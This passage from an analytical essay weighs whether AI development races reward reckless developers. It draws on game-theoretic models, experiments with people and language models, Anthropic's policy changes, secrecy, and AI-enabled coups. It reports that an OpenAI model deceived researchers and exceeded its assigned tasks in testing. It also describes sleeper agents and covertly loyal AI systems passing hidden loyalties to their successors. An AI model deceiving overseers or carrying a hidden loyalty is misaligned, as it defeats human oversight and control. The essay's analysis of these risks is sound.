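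Careless habits can spread even if no developer starts out careless. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies what happens when players copy strategies that do well. Its simulated developers race in pairs. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

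Han and colleagues conclude that developers who ignore safety are "bound to win" when the final prize is close and worth much more than anything developers can earn along the way, unless the chance of a setback is high. Two thresholds determine the outcome. Let *v* be the speed of an unsafe developer, with a safe developer's speed equal to 1, and let *p* be the chance of a setback.

Two safe developers share the prize equally, as do two unsafe ones. The unsafe pair reaches it *v* times as fast, but each developer in it loses its share with probability *p*. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when *v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

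The second threshold determines which strategy spreads. When an opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer gets half of the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, with both amounts multiplied by *v*(1 − *p*). Safety is the better choice only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*).

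If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the chance of a setback is between 0.33 and 0.78, all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but they end up copying the unsafe ones. When the prize is far away, everyday earnings matter more, and safe strategies usually do better if setbacks are common enough or others often detect unsafe behaviour.

This model supports premise 2 more directly than Armstrong and colleagues' does, because in it a developer that ignores safety beats one that doesn't. But part of this result comes from the assumption that when an unsafe developer loses the prize to a setback, its careful rival doesn't get it. If the surviving rival took the prize and setbacks struck the two developers independently, the second threshold would fall from 0.78 to about 0.59. The model also describes strategies spreading over many races as developers watch and copy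 one another, whereas a single race for a decisive advantage might end before developers could copy a winner.

Moving first can also be a mistake. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two identical firms that can release an AI system now or spend a period testing it. Suppose the system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and that one firm releasing immediately would gain 1 if the system is safe and lose 1 if it isn't. Its expected loss is 0.10. Testing would reveal for certain whether the system is safe, and the firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is.

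If both firms waited, they would share the market equally. A firm that released first and kept 80% of the market after its rival joined would gain 30 percentage points in the 45% of cases where the systems were safe. This expected gain of 0.135 exceeds the expected loss, so both firms release immediately. If the first firm would keep only 60%, the expected gain is 0.045 and both wait. At 65%, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to do so.

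When testing is unreliable, a firm may learn more by watching its rival's release than by running its own tests, so each may instead wait for the other to take the risk. Because the firms are identical, the model doesn't show which kind of developer wins, only when developers will release too early or too late. Still, a patient firm can benefit from a bold rival's mistakes if those mistakes are recoverable, as they are in the model, where a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period. Patience would bring no such benefit if the first serious failure were a global catastrophe.

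### More risk without a different kind of winner

Some models concern only the danger of the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

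Giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to benefit from building the technology, and extra resources can make it safer. Above that number, they keep racing even though they expect its harms to outweigh its benefits, and extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

These results don't identify which firm wins, although a larger field would slightly strengthen any selection effect.

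The models disagree about how rivals respond to one firm's restraint. According to an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint has this effect only if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab receives anyway. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. A cautious developer therefore can't rely on rivals slowing down to protect its chance of winning.

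A developer can take the lead without being any less careful than its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two identical firms that decide when to stop advancing a dangerous technology. If being ahead is valuable enough, one firm may stop early while the other continues and becomes the leader, and either firm could be the one that stops. The paper also shows that if each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic who will never stop, both continue until disaster strikes, even if neither is a fanatic.

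Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also weakens one argument for self-selection. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that firms might join a race they expect to end badly because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win. Both cautious and reckless developers could reason this way, so deciding to compete in such a race is only weak evidence of bad values.

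## Do good intentions survive competitive pressure?

A well-intentioned group could win control of advanced AI and still disappoint its backers, because competing might have changed it. Researchers have looked for such changes in simplified races between people and between AI systems. How AI companies have treated their safety commitments since 2023 is more direct evidence, but harder to interpret.

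### A race game with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

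Choosing Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units, and the opponent earned 0.6. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

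Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% cap, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

These rules reward a small amount of risk-taking. The table gives a player's expected earnings, in units, over nine rounds against someone who always chooses Safe.

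| Cap on the risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

Even under the 90% cap, one Unsafe choice raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to 99, because it is enough to win the whole prize. If the opponent makes the same choice in the same round, they tie and can each expect only 54 units, less than if both had stayed Safe. Even a player who dislikes danger can choose Unsafe if they suspect the other will get ahead.

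Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held among the 338 people in the main analysis. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps. The researchers later added the 10% cap, under which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

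Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't planned to test. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were a little over twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. Players who began by choosing Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were no more careful.

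These results suggest that how people behave in a race depends more on what a rival does than on a fixed taste for risk. Testing the players' attitudes to risk beforehand would have revealed almost nothing about how they would race. Backers who choose a careful group may therefore not be able to rely on it to stay careful. The results are also some evidence against the idea that races select for risk tolerance, since people who liked gambles were no more likely to take the risks that won races.

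### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played this game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, two Claude models 22% and 33%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The people in the original experiment chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's conduct in this game may therefore reflect whoever wrote its instructions more than any lasting disposition of its own.

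It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven in their main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time.

Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers in both versions, by 16 percentage points among people and about 20 among the models. The rules guarantee that an outright winner chose Unsafe more often, because both players complete the same number of rounds and each Unsafe choice adds an extra half-step. The only finding is therefore the size of the gap, and 16 percentage points is about one and a half extra Unsafe choices in a nine-round race. Premise 2, that ruthlessness and risk tolerance help a contender win, is partly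 built into the game, so the result can't confirm it.

Races with three to five players show how easily a selection effect can look like adaptation. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). With a bold executive, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading (63%) than when it was last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players that choose Unsafe more often move faster and so are more likely to be in the lead, not because being ahead made them less careful.

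Neither experiment tested good intentions, because a setback harmed only the player who took the risk. A generous player therefore had no more reason to choose Safe than a selfish one. The players were also strangers who couldn't talk, make agreements or build a reputation, and they had no staff or regulators to answer to. Everyone raced, so no comparison group developed the same technology without a rival. The experiments therefore can't show that competition changed anyone's values, or how a company would behave when its mistakes could kill other people.

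### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the obvious company to examine because its founders started it out of concern about AI safety. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

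The policy had some effect. In a post of 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop better ways of blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic put stricter safeguards into force in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. If they were partly imitating Anthropic, developers can copy a rival's caution as well as its risk-taking.

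Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an October 2024 revision that allowed six months of model improvements between evaluations, up from three. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level in advance. In May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards took effect, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for each change. It argued, for instance, that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks the standard addressed. The commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards stayed in place.

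Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons in its post. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, governments had done little about AI safety, in a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. Third, some safeguards that more capable models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

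In the policy itself, Anthropic gives a reason that has more to do with competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive made the same point to *Time*, questioning whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

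By the company's own account, competition changed its conduct. The expectation of pressure was enough, since the change came before any rival had forced the company to choose between pausing and keeping up.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing the risks well, it will delay until it can match them. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, still has an appendix on these commitments.

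The two situations are far apart. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Its promises now resemble the strategy of a player who chooses Safe as long as the opponent does. They also fit the race models in which a developer can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic plans some safeguards whatever its rivals do, but it presents many of them as public goals rather than firm commitments.

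Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Breaking them would not in itself show that its values had changed. A group that cared only about reducing the total risk might abandon a pledge if it expected that keeping it would give careless rivals the lead, but a group that had come to want the lead for its own sake would probably give the same explanation.

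Because both kinds of group might drop the pledge, the decision is fairly weak evidence that Anthropic's values have changed. For example, an observer might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they have. If a company with changed values would drop the pledge 90% of the time and one with unchanged values 60% of the time, seeing it dropped raises that probability only to 60%. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks a well-intentioned company would almost never break such a pledge should draw a much stronger conclusion.

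### The case that Anthropic has changed

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI that Anthropic itself says could concentrate power and escape human control. They also say it used its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, in a flotation that raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

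More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories disagreed about many things but all saw a threat in a company that had persuaded itself the world would be better off if it dominated (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

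Hendrycks's worry applies to any intended actor. A group that believes its victory would be good for the world can justify almost any step that makes victory more likely, even if its belief is sincere. But the statement is an accusation by people who disagree about what a safe company would do, some of whom have founded other AI companies. It adds little to the evidence that Anthropic's values changed. "Quietly" is also a poor description of the February decision, which Anthropic explained publicly at length when announcing it.

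Anthropic's own plans give the critics more support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examined the document that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares. Anthropic's central business plan in the filing is to have AI do the work of improving AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, and thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But companies write prospectuses for investors, so this one may understate what Anthropic would give up for safety.

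The filing also matters to anyone who would back Anthropic for its unusual governance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a formal role in overseeing the company, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If the founders' values changed, the trust might not be able to stop them.

An organisation can also change without anyone in it changing their mind, if the people who object leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher with three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). One resignation can't show how common this view is. But if the most worried employees are the most likely to leave, each departure makes the remaining staff slightly more comfortable with racing, on average.

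The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI and had all gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Because the four companies have different founders and aims, shared pressure is a more likely explanation than the character of any one of them. Some of that pressure may have come from governments as customers rather than from the race. Anthropic also still sought limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in its dispute with the Pentagon.

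Competition has not made the companies alike, though. The index gave failing grades only to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In a statement to Axios, Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

These remaining differences matter to a backer because there is little point in choosing between companies if competition makes them all the same. If competition makes every company somewhat worse, the one the backer supports might still be better than its rivals, although worse than the backer expected.

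### A developer that accepted a cost

OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for the sake of safety. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not launch the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model would do without human help.

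Cancelling the launch probably hurt OpenAI only modestly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it already had a new flagship on sale, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or ignores instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel. A company can also still use a cancelled model in its own research, which could matter more in a race to automate AI development. The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes delay a product under pressure, but not that one would accept losing the race.

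The decision also concerned only one product. Dropping a pledge to pause is more relevant to the objection, because it affects what a company will do when safety conflicts directly with keeping the lead. We would expect a small sacrifice from a sincere company, but also from an ambitious one that wants to avoid scandals and new laws.

### What Anthropic's lead could mean

In November 2026, Anthropic, whose founders started it because of safety concerns, had the top-ranked public AI model. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in a 17 November post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

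On one reading, developers can be careful and still lead. A reputation for safety may attract researchers and customers, and work on making models follow instructions also makes them more useful. Critics who accuse Anthropic of using its safety reputation to court investors and employees partly support this reading, since they assume that the reputation helps. But a company can gain from a reputation for care that it no longer deserves. Neither of the two top-ranked models came from the three developers with failing grades in the safety index, which also fits this reading, although leading companies may just have more money to spend on safety.

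The other reading is that competing for the lead changed the company. It reached the top of the ranking nine months after dropping its unconditional pledge to pause, with a business plan that depended on self-improving AI. On this view, it is no longer the company a supporter would have chosen in 2023.

Another possibility is that Anthropic changed little and its supporters misjudged it from the start. In the February post, the company says it expected in 2023 that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped governments would act in time. If so, it may always have been willing to keep racing without government action. Competition would then have exposed its supporters' mistake without causing it.

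The order of events can't show whether dropping the pledge produced Anthropic's lead. One check would be to apply the old policy to the models Anthropic has released since February. If they would all have met its requirements, dropping the pledge didn't produce the lead. If one of them would have triggered a pause, Anthropic leads partly because it no longer has to stop. The check might be inconclusive, because the old policy left the requirements for its highest levels largely undefined and Anthropic found the thresholds hard to apply.

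Records of internal decisions would help more, because they could show whether Anthropic's leaders considered pausing, what they thought they would lose by it, and whether they loosened rules mainly when those rules were about to constrain the company. Surveys of employees who joined and left in different years could show whether turnover had changed the company's values.

Another test is whether a company supports laws that would bind every developer. In Gan's model of three identical labs, a rule that slows all of them leaves each with the same chance of winning, so a developer that takes risks only because its rivals do should welcome such a rule. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar demand in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether the fact that others would build superintelligence less safely can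 justify building it, but argues that anyone who tries has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

On this test, Anthropic's record is mixed. In its policy, it recommends that third parties judge the safety of every leading developer's systems, and it says earlier versions of the policy helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the Center for AI Safety accuses it of lobbying to weaken safety bills. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the existing proposal it resembled. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

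The most direct test would come if Anthropic gained a clear lead in AI that can greatly accelerate research. Its policy says it would then delay for as long as safety required. Doing so would be strong evidence that competition had changed its conduct without changing its aims. But the promise ends if Anthropic stops believing its lead is significant, and a company that had come to value winning would have a strong motive to think its rivals were close behind.

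## Does secrecy help, and who could take control from the leading developer?

Premise 2 lists secrecy, along with ruthlessness and risk tolerance, as something that helps a contender win. A contender might guard its research to keep its lead over rivals, but honest companies do this too, so a winner that did so need not have bad values. A contender might also hide a seizure of power from people who would stop it, which only helps someone who is willing to deceive.

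### Guarding a lead

A developer that publishes its methods helps its rivals catch up. Even an unexplained demonstration shows them that the goal is achievable. Secrecy may also delay regulation, since officials can't easily write rules for abilities they don't know about.

But secrecy slows a developer down. Researchers who can't publish find it harder to build a reputation, so some will work elsewhere. Investors want to see what they are paying for. Outside experts can't point out mistakes in work they haven't seen. Secrecy is also hard to keep for a company that sells its AI, because every customer, including its rivals, can see much of what it can do.

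The net gain from secrecy could be small. In Gan's main scenario, described earlier, each month of lead raises a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 8%. If secrecy delays copying by three months but slows the lab's own research by two, the lab gains one month of lead, and its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals rises from 33% to about 35%.

Governments can keep projects secret more easily than companies can. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, took about 0.4% of the country's GDP by 1944, and it never had to show investors a product. Anthropic had to file a long public account of its business before it could sell shares. Secrecy would also become easier for everyone if AI took over the research, because a developer would have fewer people to recruit and keep quiet. AI companies may therefore become less open than they are today.

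A developer can also keep a system from the public but not from the government. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it, then gave government partners access. Selective secrecy like this protects a lead while leaving some outsiders able to object.

### When rivals know each other's strength

Secrecy between rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the competitor with the highest score (capability minus safety) always wins. In the new model, two states compete and a higher score only improves a state's odds. The size of the improvement depends on the race's *decisiveness*, *m*. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2 and a 73% chance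 when *m* is 10.

If two states are equally capable and know it, and both have set their safety at *s*, one can raise its chance of winning by *m*ε/4 by lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. If each state also thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, taking a win from its rival is worth *s*, the probability that the technology works safely, so the expected gain is *m*ε*s*/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway and those wins are now less likely to be safe by ε. The gain equals the loss when *s* = 2/*m*.

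If *m* is 2 or less, even bitter enemies with equal capability take full precautions. If *m* is 10, they set their safety at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A known gap in capability makes the race safer. With *m* still at 10, the model's equations give a 58% chance of disaster if one state is 0.5 ahead and about 10% if it is 1.1 ahead.

Revealing capabilities therefore leads states to relax if they discover that they are far apart, and to cut corners if they discover that they are close. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found that information can raise risk, but they assumed that even the smallest lead was decisive. Risk is usually lowest when states don't know even their own capabilities.

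Nobody knows how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. If AI sped up AI research, a small lead could grow into a large one, which would make the race more decisive and open information more dangerous. The model also leaves out agreements between rivals. If they agreed to slow down, each would need to know something about the other's work to check that it was complying.

Both states in the model have the same preferences, so it can't show that secretive contenders win more often. It does suggest that a contender narrowly ahead gains by hiding its progress, because a rival that saw how close the race was would speed up. A contender far ahead may do better to show its strength and persuade its rival to give up. Both tactics make sense whatever the contender's values.

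Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own programme low priority, launched one four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no such race. Soviet boasts about long-range missiles backfired because the US Air Force believed them and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. These few selected cases show how the model might apply but can't test it.

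### The race for the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt, which helped start the American programme. The fear was reasonable because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the year before, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists.

But the German army gave up on building a bomb in 1942. Allied investigators learned how far behind Germany was only in late 1944, when they captured documents from its scientists. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that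 this was very unlikely, though some remained nervous until the test.

Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". German secrecy had given Germany's enemies a reason to race without giving Germany an advantage. Similarly, during the Cold War, the American defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg helped to plan for nuclear war believing that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He later learned that the United States had about ten times as many.

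These cases are a warning for anyone who wants to back one well-intentioned group. Such a group may sincerely believe that a dangerous rival is close behind, and secrecy on both sides makes that belief hard to correct. The group may also keep believing it after the evidence for it is gone. Starting the bomb project in 1939 was defensible given what Szilard knew, but the work continued even though the reason for it had gone by the end of 1944.

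Szilard also had no control over the weapon he had helped to create. He and others had started the project out of fear of Germany, but by July 1945 the government was preparing to use the bomb on Japan. That month, he and dozens of other scientists signed a petition against using it without first offering Japan a chance to surrender on published terms, but the petition didn't affect the decision.

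Secrecy didn't keep the bomb from the Soviet Union either. The Manhattan Project's managers told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its main laboratory, still passed the design to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. American intelligence analysts had thought the most likely date was 1953.

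A stolen AI model could be more useful than a stolen bomb design. After stealing the bomb design, Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and factories to produce plutonium, whereas an AI model is a set of files that a thief can run on any suitable chips. But if the original developer was improving its AI quickly, a thief that took the model without the ability to improve it would soon fall behind again.

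### Hiding a seizure of power

Seizing power has always required many helpers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes three ways advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy.

The simplest way to take control is to replace people with AI systems that obey their institution's leader. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order and civil servants can leak it, but an AI workforce might do neither. Forethought imagines a head of state who argues that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Officials rushing to match a rival country never settle what the robots should do when an order conflicts with the law. In another example, a company's managers reject ethical limits on an AI that works as an engineer because they think these would reduce productivity.

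Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff, so nobody in these examples needs to be planning a coup when the systems are introduced. A popular president could also press ahead openly despite protests and resignations, so secrecy isn't necessary.

Secret loyalties, in which an AI system covertly serves one person or group, depend on secrecy. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems used by the armed forces. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to create such loyalties, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who might have noticed.

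Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real aims until they have a chance to act on them. These experiments show that hidden aims are possible, but not that a secret loyalty could survive years of testing by people looking for one. Forethought expects detection to be hardest when a project is far ahead of the bodies that inspect it, which is also when an attempt to seize control would be most likely to succeed.

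The remaining danger is that a few people keep the strongest AI for themselves. Executives or officials might restrict access for security reasons, or because they want all the computing power for research. They would then have help with strategy, persuasion, weapons and hacking that nobody else could match. If outsiders didn't know the system existed, they would have no reason to prepare for its use.

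Each of these dangers can make the others worse. A chief executive with sole access to the best AI could use it to create secret loyalties that other people's tools can't detect, and a head of state could use it to work out how to place loyal systems in the armed forces. All three dangers require AI that outperforms leading experts at tasks such as planning and cyberattacks. Forethought judged that the systems of April 2025 were far from this level. Loyal workforces and secret loyalties also require governments or armies to hand important work to AI. The argument is therefore a forecast, and no one has yet used AI in any of these ways to take over a state.

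If the forecast is right, it supports premise 2 more strongly than anything about trade secrets does, because secret loyalties help only someone willing to betray colleagues and the public, while guarding research helps honest and dishonest developers about equally.

Backers therefore need to trust everyone in a position to take over the project, not just the person in charge. If ten people could do so and each has an independent 2% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is about 18%. Giving fewer people access lowers that chance, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice or resist an attempt by the rest. This makes it more significant that one of Anthropic's security standards doesn't cover threats from sophisticated insiders.

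Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that training human-level AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He says secrecy makes accidents more likely because, if only a small group inside one company knows what its AI can do, few people can check whether it is safe, and those few have strong incentives to believe that it is. He also says secrecy would concentrate power, because the same group would make decisions affecting everyone without having to persuade anyone else.

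The risk that openness gives dangerous technology to reckless rivals is a good reason not to publish a model or the instructions for building one. It is a much weaker reason to hide a model's existence and abilities from legislators, independent testers and most of the developer's own staff. A developer could tell those people what its AI can do while keeping its methods private, though some of the information would probably leak to rivals. Results from Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that such a leak would be most dangerous in a close and highly decisive race.

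### Building the strongest AI without controlling it

The organisation that builds the strongest AI may lose control of it to an insider or a government, or lose its lead through theft. Even moderate risks of this kind add up. As an invented example, suppose a group's backers think it has a 50% chance of building the strongest AI. If it does, they think there is a 10% chance that an insider would take over, a 20% chance that theft would wipe out the lead, and a 20% chance that a government would take charge. If these risks are independent, the group has only about a 29% chance of ending up in control with its lead intact (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8).

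In 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, tested how far a developer can set conditions on a government's use of its AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good working relationship before the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses that it denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

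In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which he believed could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

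Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The department's main argument was about its dependence on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official who wrote its risk assessment, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department, made the argument more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a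 supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it could not access or switch off a model once the department was running it. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. It said that it had stated its limits openly and that the government was punishing it for doing so.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. The table lists their main findings. The district court's findings come from its order, and the appeals court's come from the account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

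| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Defence purchasing law, section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The department won, 2–1 |
| Does Anthropic fit the legal definition? | No, the law concerns sabotage by an adversary | Yes, a company's motives don't matter |
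| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the department was running it | Yes, by training each new version |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

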